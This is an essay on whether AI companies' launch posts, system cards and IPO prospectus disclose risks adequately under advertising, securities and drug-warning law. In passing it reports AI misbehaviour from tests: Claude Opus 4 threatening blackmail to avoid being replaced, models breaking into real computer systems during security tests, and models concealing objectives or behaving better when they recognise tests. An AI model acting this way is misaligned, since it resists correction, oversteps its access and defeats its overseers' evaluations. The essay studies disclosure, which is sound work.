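German courts look first at how false the eye-catching claim is. An advertiser can correct a half-true claim by putting an asterisk in the eye-catching text that leads to a clear note, but can't correct a flatly false claim this way. In 2014, Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted an advertisement for a "complete" bedroom that pictured a bed with a mattress, although the text explained that the mattress was not included and there was no asterisk. The court reasoned that people read a short advertisement in full before making a large and lasting purchase.

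The British advertising code lets qualifications clarify a claim but not contradict it. The Advertising Standards Authority applies the code to companies' own websites as well as to paid advertisements. It can have a claim withdrawn but can't impose fines.

### One sentence from a launch post

In the Fable 5 launch post, Anthropic promised that "Users will be informed whenever this occurs". This promise is a good test because it was literally true but did not mention the hidden safeguard.

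The FTC's test would start with the net impression, which was that Anthropic tells customers whenever it holds the model back. A regulator might not need a survey to prove this, because the implied claim is about as clear as Kraft's.

Materiality is more doubtful, because the safeguard affected so little traffic that most subscribers would probably have made the same choice if they had known about it. The company could compare this to the minor detail about brands in Litton, which fine print was enough to disclose. But the FTC considers the group that a claim addresses. It matters a good deal to engineers who build AI systems and pay for the model's full ability whether a bad answer might be deliberate.

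The system card would probably not excuse the sentence. It contradicted the impression the sentence gave instead of refining it, which would also be a problem under the British code. The link failed the FTC's guidance too, because the post's reference to a "wider suite of safeguards" did not indicate that one was hidden. In a German court, a clear note beside the half-true sentence about informing users might have corrected it, but a note might not have been enough for Anthropic's claim to discuss "each" new safeguard, because that claim was false. Anthropic's best argument would be the Australian one, that developers choosing a supplier study what they buy, as the quick backlash suggests.

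On balance, the FTC would have the better case, but the case would be small because it would be hard to calculate what anyone lost before Anthropic reversed the policy.

### Bystanders, praise and public debate

Consumer law protects people in their decisions about a product. It does little for bystanders, such as the potential victims of a biological attack, who aren't deciding whether to buy it. They get some indirect protection, because the FTC doesn't ask whether consumers' preferences are justified. If many customers would rather buy from a careful company, a false claim to be careful can be material. But this protects bystanders only as far as buyers care about them. Separate rules protect investors in their decisions about shares.

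The FTC also generally doesn't pursue "puffing" (exaggeration that ordinary consumers don't take seriously) or honest opinions whose source and limits consumers understand. OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra as "the world's most intelligent" model is probably puffing. "Most aligned" is closer to a factual comparison, and a regulator could ask what evidence OpenAI had for it.

Calling a product "safe" is legally riskier than it looks. In 1972 the FTC ruled against Firestone over an advertisement headlined "The Safe Tire", finding that it implied every tire was free of defects. An appeals court upheld the decision although only about 15 percent of the people surveyed had read the slogan that way. The FTC cited the case in its 1983 statement as an example of the "scrupulous accuracy" it requires on safety. In the same statement, it wrote that it generally treats expert opinions as statements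 of fact, and an AI company is especially expert on its own model. Even so, few people expect software to be free of faults, so they may read "safe for general use" as a weaker claim than "The Safe Tire". A company that honestly judges a risk to be "low", on evidence it describes accurately, would be hard to hold liable for deception even if other experts disagreed.

The First Amendment sets another limit. It doesn't protect misleading commercial speech, but it strongly protects speech on public questions, and companies engage in both. The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2015) covers only commercial speech and refers to the factors the agency used in a 1988 decision about R.J. Reynolds. The tobacco company had published an essay-like advertisement about a study of heart disease and argued that it was contributing to a scientific debate. The FTC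 decided that such a text could still be commercial speech because the company had paid to publish it and it discussed the health effects of the company's own product.

The boundary of commercial speech is still unsettled. After critics accused Nike of using sweatshops, the company defended itself in press releases and letters. A Californian sued it for misleading consumers, and California's highest court held in 2002 that Nike's statements were commercial speech. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding the question, and the parties settled.

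A launch post that describes a product and lists its price is almost certainly commercial speech. It is less clear how a court would treat Greg Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era", which promoted a model but also expressed a view on a question of public interest. An executive's essay on whether advanced AI will be safe would probably have the strongest protection, even if it reassured more people than the launch post did.

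## When does securities law treat a published fact as buried?

Courts expect investors to read the documents a company sends them, whereas they assume that shoppers only glance at advertisements. The defense that a worrying finding was already in the system card is therefore stronger, up to a point, under securities law than under the net-impression test for advertisements. Judges have treated facts as adequately disclosed when they appeared in footnotes, exhibits and even other firms' filings. They have objected when a company said something prominently and corrected it at the back of a document, or left investors to assemble a fact from scattered pieces.

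These rules already cover some launch posts. A company whose shares trade in the United States can be liable if it knowingly or recklessly misleads investors in a public statement, including a product announcement. This has applied to Alphabet, Google's parent company, since 2004 and to Anthropic since November 2026. Customers and bystanders can't sue under these rules.

### A footnote on the second-to-last page

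The Providence and Worcester, a New England railroad company, gave shareholders one vote for each of their first 50 shares but only one for every 20 shares after that, so someone with 1,050 shares had 100 votes. In a prospectus for an exchange of shares, the company described this system in the opening summary and again in the body, but it mentioned only in a footnote to its financial statements that a court had recently struck the system down.

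In Blanchette v. Providence & Worcester (1977), a federal court in Delaware held that a footnote couldn't correct the descriptions that came before it. A later court explained that the footnote was on the second-to-last page and had "radically changed" very significant information in the body. Greco (2017), in *Questions Raised on Required Clarity of Disclosures in SEC Filings*, traces Delaware's version of the "buried facts" doctrine to Blanchette.

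In Werner v. Werner (2001), a dispute among shareholders of a family business, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia stated the doctrine more generally. It said a company can bury a fact by hiding it in a very long document, or by releasing it in pieces so that a reasonable shareholder doesn't see how they fit together.

A case about a bank takeover is more favorable to companies. In 1982 Financial General Bankshares asked some of its shareholders to give up their shares for $28 each in a merger with a company controlled by a group of Middle Eastern investors. Two of Financial General's directors, Clark Clifford and Robert Altman, were also the investors' lawyers and held posts in the investors' companies. The proxy statement, the document a company sends shareholders before a vote, covered the two men's directorships on pages 14 and 15, their law firm's work for the investors on page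 16 and other posts on page 20. A few of their titles appeared only in the annexes. Irving Kas, a shareholder, sued, arguing that the company had fragmented and buried the conflict of interest.

Writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, Wald (1986) rejected the claim in *Irving Kas, et al., Appellants v. Financial General Bankshares, Inc., et al*. A disclosure fails under the doctrine only if there is "some conceivable danger" that a reasonable shareholder would miss how the scattered facts relate and what they mean together. Anyone who had read as far as page 20 knew that both men had very close ties to the buyers, and the annexes only added detail. The company didn't have to use the words "potential conflict of interest" because any reasonable shareholder could see one.

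The most important fact about that takeover may have been missing from the document. In 1991 the Federal Reserve alleged that BCCI, a foreign bank, had secretly gained control of the company through front men. The buried-facts doctrine concerns where a company puts the facts it publishes, so it does not apply to facts the company withholds.

Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears many disputes between American companies and their shareholders, has usually refused to apply the doctrine. Greco describes four refusals:

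- **Weingarden v. Meenan Oil (1985):** the company reported recent grants of stock options on pages 30 and 31 of a proxy statement instead of at the beginning.
- **TCG Securities v. Southern Union (1990):** the company described pending litigation in a footnote. It had also covered the litigation in the body of an annual report, which it attached and cited throughout.
- **Cinerama v. Technicolor (1991):** shareholders had to open an exhibit to learn how many shares each director had committed to a related sale. The court thought that looking there was a natural thing to do.
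- **Columbia Pipeline (2017):** the company didn't disclose that Goldman Sachs, its adviser, owned part of the buyer. Goldman had disclosed this in a 319-page filing of its own.

In 2006 the same court refused to help a hedge fund that had missed a deadline for nominating directors. The company had announced its shareholder meeting in the seventh paragraph of a 34-paragraph press release about its finances, with no mention of the meeting in the headline or subheadings. The court didn't approve of the placement, but thought professional analysts who read carefully would have found the announcement.

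Two weeks after Columbia Pipeline, the court reached the opposite result in Vento v. Curry. A company proposing a merger had not disclosed how much its financial adviser would earn from lending for the deal. The defendants argued that shareholders could calculate the amount. A table in the registration statement listed $14.025 million in financing fees, and roughly 100 pages into an earlier filing, the company had reported that an affiliate of the adviser was supplying 40 percent of the debt, which implied a fee of about $5.6 million. The court blocked the vote, saying that investors would expect all material facts about an adviser's conflicts "in plain English in one place".

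Greco reconciles the two 2017 decisions by pointing out that Goldman owned more of its client than of the buyer, so its interests favored the shareholders it was advising. On that reading, Columbia Pipeline only weakly supports leaving an important fact in someone else's 319-page document. Greco advises companies that rely on another filing to refer to it expressly and explain what investors can learn from it.

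In these cases, where a fact appears matters less than how it affects the more prominent statement. The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 resembles the railroad's footnote because it reversed the impression that Anthropic tells users when it holds the model back. The close call on biological weapons is more like the bank directors' titles, since Anthropic had already said in the launch post that it was no longer sure its old filter was enough.

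### When does the truth cancel a misleading claim?

A reader may see both the misleading claim and the accurate facts. The U.S. Supreme Court considered that situation in *Virginia Bankshares, Inc. v. Sandberg* (1991). The company from the Kas case, renamed First American Bankshares, wanted to buy the last 15 percent of a Virginia bank's shares for $42 each. In a proxy statement, the bank's directors told the minority shareholders that they had approved the deal because it offered a "high value". They supported this by stating that the price was about 30 percent above the market price and 26 percent above book value, which is the value of the bank's assets minus its debts, as shown in its accounts.

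*Brief For The Securities And Exchange Commission*, which the SEC and FDIC filed in the case, says that an officer of both First American and the bank told the investment firm assessing the price that a figure around $40 was under consideration. The firm then found $42 fair. It earned $25,000 for its opinion and would get another $75,000 if the merger went through. The proxy statement disclosed the fees but called the firm "independent". A jury sided with Doris Sandberg, a minority shareholder, and awarded her another $18 a share.

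The companies argued that a misleading description is harmless if the document also contains the facts. The Supreme Court agreed that a company isn't liable if true statements discredit a misleading one so plainly that nobody is likely to believe it. But it held that the company can still be liable if it would take a financial analyst to spot the conflict, because a proxy statement is supposed to inform shareholders. The book value left out a rise in the value of the bank's property, and there was evidence that the bank was worth more than $60 a share as a going business. Shareholders couldn't have learned either fact from the comparison of book value with $42.

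Sandberg lost anyway because First American's subsidiary owned 85 percent of the bank and could approve the merger alone. A majority of the justices therefore held that the minority shareholders hadn't shown that the proxy statement caused their loss.

The regulators observe in their brief that obvious contradictions are "self-deterring", because a company that prints the truth beside a false description draws attention to the conflict. A company that wants to mislead will therefore avoid them, and the contradictions that remain will tend to be hard to see. This reasoning applies less well to AI companies, because different teams may write the launch post and the system card. Anthropic's promise to discuss "each" new safeguard openly conflicted with its system card, and critics noticed within hours.

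The Virginia Bankshares test gives different results for two of Anthropic's other statements. In the card, the company called Fable 5 its most robust generally available model against prompt injection and, six pages later, reported that attacks on its browsing succeeded 13 times as often as attacks on Opus 4.8. A reader who sees both needs no special training to notice the problem, but would need considerable expertise to judge whether the tests of biological abilities are consistent with "safe for general use". The facts in the card could therefore neutralize the claim about robustness but not the word "safe", and only for people who opened the card.

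A company could not fully defend a word like "low" by calling it an opinion. The Supreme Court held that directors can be liable for a description like "high" if they don't believe it and the facts contradict it. The same reasoning would apply if a listed AI company told investors that a risk was "low" while its executives thought otherwise. No evidence suggests that Anthropic's executives disbelieved what the company said about Fable 5.

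### Can the market read on everyone's behalf?

Securities law also offers a defense, called truth on the market, that doesn't depend on the ordinary investor reading anything. In Basic v. Levinson (1988), the Supreme Court allowed investors to sue over misleading statements they had never seen, because the price of a widely traded share reflects what companies say in public. The same reasoning can help defendants, because if the truth had already reached the market, the price reflected that too and the misleading statement did no harm.

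Suppose a company announces that its browsing assistant is secure, and its shares trade at $100. A few analysts read the technical report, find that the assistant is easy to hijack and conclude that the shares are worth $90. To make money, they sell until the price falls to about $90. A retiree who buys the next day without reading the report pays the same price as the best-informed fund, so the analysts' trading has protected the retiree from overpaying.

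It may not matter to investors that so few people download annual reports, because one well-funded trader who reads them can move a price. A stock market can therefore need far fewer readers than a software market, where Bakos and colleagues calculated that at least 20 percent of buyers would have to read license terms before sellers had a reason to improve them.

Courts disagree about how readily to assume that this has happened. The stricter approach comes from In re Apple Computer Securities Litigation (1989), about the Lisa, an office computer launched in 1983, and its new disk drive, nicknamed Twiggy. The Lisa sold badly, and Apple's shares fell. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected most of the investors' claims about the computer because newspapers and magazines had already published about 20 articles on the risks. It let them continue with a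 claim about the disk drive. Apple had praised Twiggy's reliability and testing in a press release, although its internal tests had found serious problems that the press had not reported.

The court held that corrective information must reach the public with enough "intensity and credibility" to counterbalance the company's one-sided message, so a technically public fact may not be enough. Under this test, the press corrected the launch post's misleading promise about informing users, because reporters and prominent researchers attacked the hidden safeguard within a day. The poor browsing result is closer to Twiggy, because it was on page 97 and few people beyond specialists such as Simula's researchers seem to have discussed it.

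The federal appeals court in Philadelphia took the more lenient approach in a 2005 case about the drug company Merck. Merck had disclosed in a 2002 filing that a subsidiary was counting as revenue the copayments that patients paid to pharmacists, and its share price hardly moved. Two months later, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter used figures from the filing to estimate the total at $4.6 billion, and the shares fell. The court held that an efficient market must have absorbed the news on the day of the filing, even though working out the total took some arithmetic. The fall after the article suggests that it hadn't. If professional investors can overlook billions of dollars in a document they have good reason to study, the public can hardly rely on experts to find everything in a system card.

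The public's larger problem is that no price protects it in this way. When an expert finds a fault in a chatbot, the subscription doesn't get cheaper. A discount wouldn't solve the problem anyway. An investor who pays less for a risky share is compensated for the risk, but a patient who pays less for bad medical advice still gets the bad advice. People who never use the model wouldn't receive a discount at all.

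### Anthropic's warning to investors

The market mechanism also works poorly for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, because there is no trading price yet for experts to correct. Courts have been reluctant to find that IPO shares trade in an efficient market. The prospectus therefore has to inform buyers by itself. If it misstates or omits a material fact, buyers can recover losses from the company without proving that anyone meant to deceive them.

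Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the risk factors section at 69,800 words, compared with 50,400 for the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta. The whole document is 335 pages long, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. At 200 words a minute, the risk factors alone would take nearly six hours to read. When a company's risk factors run past 15 pages, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires it to also summarize the main ones in no more than two pages near the front.

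ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the gravest warning in full. Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised", inside and outside the company, that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards. It was more direct in saying that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help people trying to develop chemical or biological weapons, and that its safeguards "are incomplete". Anthropic also disclosed, Mills reported, that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests and that its models had behaved in ways resembling blackmail.

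*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) highlights two further admissions. Anthropic says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result". It also says the whole insurance industry might not have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

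The opening is much more cheerful. According to ABC News, Anthropic began by calling AI one of the most consequential technologies in human history. It wrote that, "if managed well", AI could speed up science, greatly increase economic growth and bring cures for major diseases within reach. It expected AI to transform the economy more than electricity or the internet had.

Anthropic's public notices about the share sale were neutral and mentioned no risks from AI. Anthropic (2026) announced the filing in a few sentences about the type of shares and where they would trade. The notice opening its roadshow, the meetings where executives pitch the shares to investors, gives only the terms. Securities law limits such notices to a short list of facts, so the omission isn't evidence of concealment. The notices also don't show how executives described the risks in the meetings.

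### Did the prospectus play down the danger?

Mills called Anthropic's S-1 filing "unusually candid", but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought it played down the danger "quite a lot". Mowshowitz objected that the filing mentioned existential risk briefly and only in the passive voice, and treated most alignment problems as ordinary business problems. In this view, the company wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as normal as possible.

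The complaint about grammar has more substance than it might seem, because "Concerns have been raised" commits Anthropic only to saying that some people are worried, and the full sentence runs to 61 words. Under the SEC's plain-English rule, companies must write their risk factors in short sentences and the active voice. The warning also gives no probability, although Nolan reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. An investor would learn much more from that estimate than from reading that colleagues have concerns.

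The charge is less convincing for the other warnings. Anthropic said in its own voice that the weapons-related abilities had already appeared and that its safeguards had already failed. Companies have a legal reason to write this way. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit let investors sue Facebook for presenting the misuse of users' data as only a possibility when it had already occurred. Anthropic's statement that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented" avoids that mistake.

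The press widely reported the filing's gravest warning. Axios, Fortune, ABC News and CBS News all put the filing's risks in their headlines, and Bloomberg quoted the key phrase in the headline of *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026). Reuters had already reported the warning from an early draft, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic warns IPO investors its AI could end humanity*. The Ninth Circuit would almost certainly find that this information had reached investors with enough intensity.

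Mowshowitz can still be right about the document, because it was reporters who made the warning prominent in their headlines, while Anthropic's own wording was "concerns have been raised". Readers of such coverage also don't learn how likely the company thinks the danger is, unless a reporter adds a figure from elsewhere, as Nolan did.

A legal claim that Anthropic buried the warning would probably fail. Investors expect to find bad news in the risk factors, and the optimistic opening doesn't contradict them because "if managed well" allows for a bad outcome. A claim that Anthropic left out the probability would be a little stronger, but Anthropic could reply that Amodei's estimate was already public.

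The prospectus is also blunter than the launch post for Fable 5. In June, Anthropic told customers that it had made the model "safe for general use" and widened its biology filter as a precaution. In October, it told investors that its best models could meaningfully help people develop weapons. Newer models and the break-ins Anthropic disclosed over the summer may explain part of the difference. But one reason is probably that the law punishes omissions from a prospectus far more reliably than omissions from a launch post.

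The prospectus is plain about AI's risks, but Chakravorti (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that it presents harms only as possible costs to Anthropic. The company even lists its own public statements about AI risk as a danger, because opponents could use them against it in court. Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, compared the filing with a register of 103 AI risks and found that it mentioned overreliance on AI once and never mentioned the loss of human skills. Chakravorti wants the company to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about harms to everyone else.

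### The sale, and OpenAI's unpublished filing

The warnings didn't put buyers off. Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares, including some from existing holders, at $70 to $78 each. On November 18 it announced a sale of 980 million at $83. The shares began trading the next day and closed at $97.17, according to *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (DMNews, 2026). By late November, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) was describing a $1 trillion public company. Critics expect the stock market to test Anthropic's promise to put safety ahead of commercial success, according to *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (McQue, 2026).

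The high price doesn't mean that investors judged the existential risk to be small. A catastrophe that destroyed humanity would wipe out every investment, so even an investor who took the warning seriously would have little reason to prefer another company's shares. Share prices therefore reveal very little about a risk that would fall on everyone at once, though markets are good at pricing the risk that one company will lose money.

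OpenAI confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC in June 2026 and said it had not decided when to sell shares (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). It appears not to have published a comparable document by early December. If OpenAI goes ahead, it must publish the filing at least 15 days before its roadshow; Anthropic waited exactly 15. Investors could then compare the risk factors in the filing with OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra as the world's most aligned model.

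## Is it enough that experts and journalists read the technical document?

An investor who never opens an annual report gets some protection from the analysts who do. AI companies can argue that system cards protect their customers and the public in the same way. On this view, companies write the cards for intermediaries, meaning anyone who reads the technical document and passes on what matters, such as a journalist, researcher, evaluator or regulator, so it is no failure if ordinary users never open a system card.

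The companies' best defense is that experts and journalists read the technical document. Most findings in a system card are hard to interpret without training. A person who hears that Mythos 5 continued staged sabotage 14 percent of the time needs to know who staged it, how older models behaved and whether anything similar could happen in real use. A launch post that listed every bad result might frighten people about the wrong ones. Outside experts also have reasons to look for whatever a company has played down, and they turned the hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 into a scandal within a day. Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, quoted Nathan Lambert's version of the argument: "the people who need information on the model are people like me", by which he meant the small minority who follow AI closely to keep it from causing major unintended harm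 to society.

### Warning the doctor instead of the patient

American law accepts this argument for prescription drugs. Under the learned-intermediary rule, a drug company that adequately warns the doctor has fulfilled its duty to warn the patient. If the doctor never mentions the danger, the patient may have a claim against the doctor but usually has none against the company. A federal appeals court gave the rule its name in Sterling Drug v. Cornish (1966), a case about a drug that had damaged a patient's eyesight. Most states now follow the rule.

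Another appeals court explained the reasoning in Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories (1974). Prescription drugs are complex, and a doctor can weigh a drug's dangers against the needs of a particular patient. But the manufacturer lost, because no doctor had made that judgment. A nurse at a public clinic in Texas had given a baby a polio vaccine, and the baby developed polio. The court held that when a clinic gives a drug to everyone who comes in, the manufacturer has to make sure that the warning reaches the patients or their parents.

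A drug company can rely on doctors to pass on its warning because patients can't get the drug without a doctor. Doctors also have a professional duty to know the warning, and a patient can sue a doctor who ignores it. Journalists and bloggers have no such duty to the people who use AI models, and nobody can sue a reporter for leaving out page 97. Anyone can also open a chatbot account without asking an expert, so for ordinary users, signing up is more like visiting the vaccine clinic than seeing a doctor.

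The comparison works much better for businesses that build products on a model. A hospital's software team picks a model for a particular use, can test it first and may have to answer for a bad choice. If the model's developer clearly warns the team in a system card that the model is easy to hijack while browsing, the developer can make a good case that it has done enough for the hospital's patients too.

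### How drug companies lose the protection

A drug company can lose the rule's protection by promoting its product too hard. The leading cases concern Chloromycetin, a Parke-Davis antibiotic. It worked well against serious infections such as typhoid, but in rare cases destroyed a patient's ability to make blood cells. The label had carried a warning since 1952, yet doctors kept prescribing the drug for minor complaints.

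In Love v. Wolf (1964), a California appeals court threw out a patient's verdict because of her lawyer's misconduct, but held that she could argue at a new trial that the drug company's sales talk had in effect canceled an adequate printed warning. California's Supreme Court applied the same idea in Stevens v. Parke-Davis (1973), a case about a woman's death. Her doctor knew about the danger, but the court held that the jury could reasonably conclude that years of advertising and sales visits had led the doctor to take it too lightly.

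Under Stevens, an expert's having read the warning doesn't settle the matter, which is awkward for AI companies. A company that tells developers a model is "safe" or "the most aligned" may weaken the effect of its own card on the readers it relies on. But the patient still has to show that promotion influenced the doctor, and the specialists who harshly criticized the Fable 5 card don't seem to have been reassured by the launch post.

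A company can also lose the protection by advertising directly to patients. Wyeth promoted Norplant, a contraceptive that doctors implanted under the skin of the arm, on television and in women's magazines. The women who sued said the advertisements stressed convenience and left out the dangers, including pain and scarring from the implant's removal. In Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories (1999), New Jersey's Supreme Court held that a company that markets a drug to patients can't rely solely on warning their doctors. The rule was based on the assumptions that patients leave such decisions to doctors and that companies have no practical way to reach patients, and a national advertising campaign undercuts both. The court didn't expect advertisements to give full medical detail, and it presumed they were adequate if they met the federal rules for drug advertising.

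Other courts have mostly declined to follow New Jersey. In Centocor v. Hamilton (2012), the Texas Supreme Court refused to make a similar exception for a woman who had seen the manufacturer's video about a drug for Crohn's disease. She watched it after her doctor had prescribed the drug, and the court saw no reason to think the video had replaced the doctor's judgment.

A launch post most resembles the Norplant campaign, since the company addresses the public directly. The usual objection to Perez, that a doctor still has to write the prescription, doesn't apply to a chatbot. So even the reasoning of courts that reject the New Jersey exception gives AI companies little help with ordinary users. No court appears to have applied the learned-intermediary rule to a system card, and these cases all concern physical injuries, so they can inform the argument but don't predict how a lawsuit would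 turn out.

### Claude Opus 4 and the blackmail test

Whatever its legal standing, relaying disclosures through experts and journalists might still work in practice. The best-known test of this began on May 22, 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and its system card. In one experiment, Anthropic's testers placed the model in an invented company and let it read the staff's email. The model learned that an engineer was about to replace it with a newer system and was having an affair. The testers also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

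The testers had designed the scenario so that the model had only two real options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. Even when the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing Opus 4's values, Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 84 percent of runs. It did so more often when the emails implied that the new system had different values.

In the launch post, Anthropic called Opus 4 the world's best coding model and mentioned extensive testing to minimize risk, but left out the blackmail. TechCrunch put the blackmail in a headline the same day, and five days later Goldman described a wave of headlines about a model that "will scheme" and had "resorted to blackmail". This is strong evidence for the companies' side, because the public heard about the blackmail even though the launch post omitted it.

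The public, however, heard a cruder version. The 84 percent figure is how often the model chose blackmail in a single scenario designed to push it toward blackmail. Anthropic wrote in the card that extreme actions by the final model were rare and difficult to elicit, though more common than in earlier models, and that the model strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. Many people who saw only the headlines seem to have concluded that Claude might blackmail *them*. Some users wrote on social media that they now distrusted both the model and Anthropic. Goldman worried that the backlash would lead other companies to publish less.

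The coverage also centered on the blackmail, which Anthropic had not ranked first. According to the card, the most concerning issue was the model's willingness to obey many kinds of clearly harmful instructions in a system prompt. In testing, for example, models acting as shopping assistants for the dark web placed orders for fentanyl and stolen identities. Anthropic attributed this partly to having accidentally left out a set of training data meant to prevent it. The company largely fixed the problem before release, which makes it less newsworthy. Still, a reader who wanted to know how carefully Anthropic trains its models would have learned more from reading about the missing data than about the blackmail.

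The blackmail story resurfaced nine months later, in February 2026, when the campaign group ControlAI posted a clip of Daisy McGregor, Anthropic's UK policy chief, speaking at a conference. She said the model could blackmail an engineer who was going to shut it off. When the host asked whether it had also been "ready to kill someone", she said yes and called this a massive concern. The clip drew 3.7 million views on X, according to Green's *When AI Blackmail Goes Viral*.

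Green argues that the finding might have stayed among specialists without the clip, and that publishing it in a dense card amounted to "effective obscurity". The finding had already made headlines in May 2025, which contradicts the first claim. The second is partly right, because millions of people reacted to McGregor's remarks as if they were news. The number of views isn't the number of people who watched, and some viewers had surely forgotten the earlier stories, but one plain sentence from an executive evidently reached many people whom the card and the first round of coverage had not.

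The second round lost context too. McGregor's answer about killing seems to refer to a different simulation, from research that Anthropic published after the card, in which models could let an executive die by canceling an emergency alert. That research also covered other companies' models. Green reports that in a standard version of the blackmail test, Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both resorted to blackmail 96 percent of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so 80 percent of the time. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, also describe blackmail in experiments with models from across the industry. People who saw only the clip would have thought Claude was unusual.

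### How closely news follows the press release

Reporters went beyond the launch post for Opus 4, but research on health news suggests that they often don't look past the announcement. Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the scientific papers behind them and the 668 news stories that resulted (*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, 2014). They counted a claim as exaggerated if it went further than the paper.

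| Type of exaggeration | Press releases with it | News stories with it, if the release exaggerated | News stories with it, if the release didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Claiming that one thing causes another | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Applying animal research to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

The journalists could have read the papers, but most of them followed the press release, including when it was wrong. The study is observational, so some of the link may come from research that both press officers and reporters are tempted to overstate. But the gaps are very large, and if reporters were checking the papers themselves, it is hard to see why they would exaggerate the same kinds of claims so much less often when the press release was accurate.

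Sumner and colleagues also found little evidence that exaggerated releases attracted more coverage. If that holds for AI, a company would lose little press coverage by describing a model more carefully.

Launches of major AI models get more scrutiny than most university research, and dozens of writers open the card on the first day. But the first stories tend to start from what the company has said, as Franzen's did with Brockman's AGI slogan. Reporters who later find a problem in the card have to correct an impression their colleagues helped create.

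### Which findings get passed on?

News of the blackmail test and of the hidden safeguard in Fable 5 spread within a day. The blackmail test had characters, a secret and a threat, and a reporter could explain it in two sentences. The safeguard was more technical, but it affected AI developers, who read system cards closely and have large followings online.

Other findings in the same documents hardly spread. Fable 5's poor browsing result mattered to customers, but to understand it, a reader has to compare two tables and know what prompt injection is.

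Much the same happened with the 186-page risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. Outside discussion seems to have centered on the company raising its rating of the danger from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) devotes separate sections to several lapses disclosed deep in the company's document. Anthropic had trained directly on misaligned behavior during a production run, and had let agents with access to sensitive resources run unmonitored and without restrictions. It had also exposed the model's chain of thought to grading. A model whose reasoning affects its grade may learn to write reasoning that looks good, and researchers who check that reasoning for bad intentions will then learn less from it.

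Some warnings in technical documents attract attention only after something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The company blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It added that it had described both faults in earlier system cards. That is a fair defense, but it also means the information had been public for some time without becoming widely known.

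Lawmakers are also intermediaries, and companies can address them directly. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) repeats a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin about a letter Anthropic sent to Congress. In the letter, the company called the break-ins "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" that connected the models to the internet, rather than a sign of misaligned goals. A member of Congress who relied on the letter would have been no better informed than a customer who relied on a launch post. Anthropic later walked the letter back, and Dario Amodei agreed that the company could have handled it better.

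These few cases suggest that findings spread beyond the cards when they make a good story or affect people who are already paying attention. Gradual declines, weak test methods and heavily qualified judgments about rare disasters tend not to spread. Nobody appears to have tracked this systematically. Unlike a doctor, who receives the whole warning and applies it to the patient, a reporter chooses whatever is most newsworthy that day.

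### What can an expert reader establish?

Even a careful reader can check only what the company included. In December 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, along with a system card. The card's test results were puzzling because o1 often did worse than the preview version released months earlier. Mowshowitz (2024) reports in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* having finished a first draft of a review before learning why. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon had explained online that the company ran some of the tests on an earlier version, which was worse at following instructions.

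The mix-up mattered for safety because a test for dangerous abilities shows only the minimum a model can do, while a company deciding whether to release it needs to know the maximum. Testing a weaker version widens that gap. Mowshowitz asked OpenAI which results applied to the released model and received no substantive answer in two days. In a later edition of the card, OpenAI stated which version each group of tests had used. It confirmed that the tests for the most dangerous capabilities were run on a near-final version and said it had judged that the results still applied.

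Specialists caught a problem that the press was unlikely to catch, but they noticed it only because the scores looked odd and an employee happened to explain them. If the earlier version had scored slightly better than the preview, the specialists might never have asked.

Evaluators with inside access can check more than other readers can. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions, so METR could see what other readers would miss. METR (2026) reviewed a later report in March 2026 and found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, but objected to the reasoning in several places. In particular, it worried that models might recognize tests and behave better during them.

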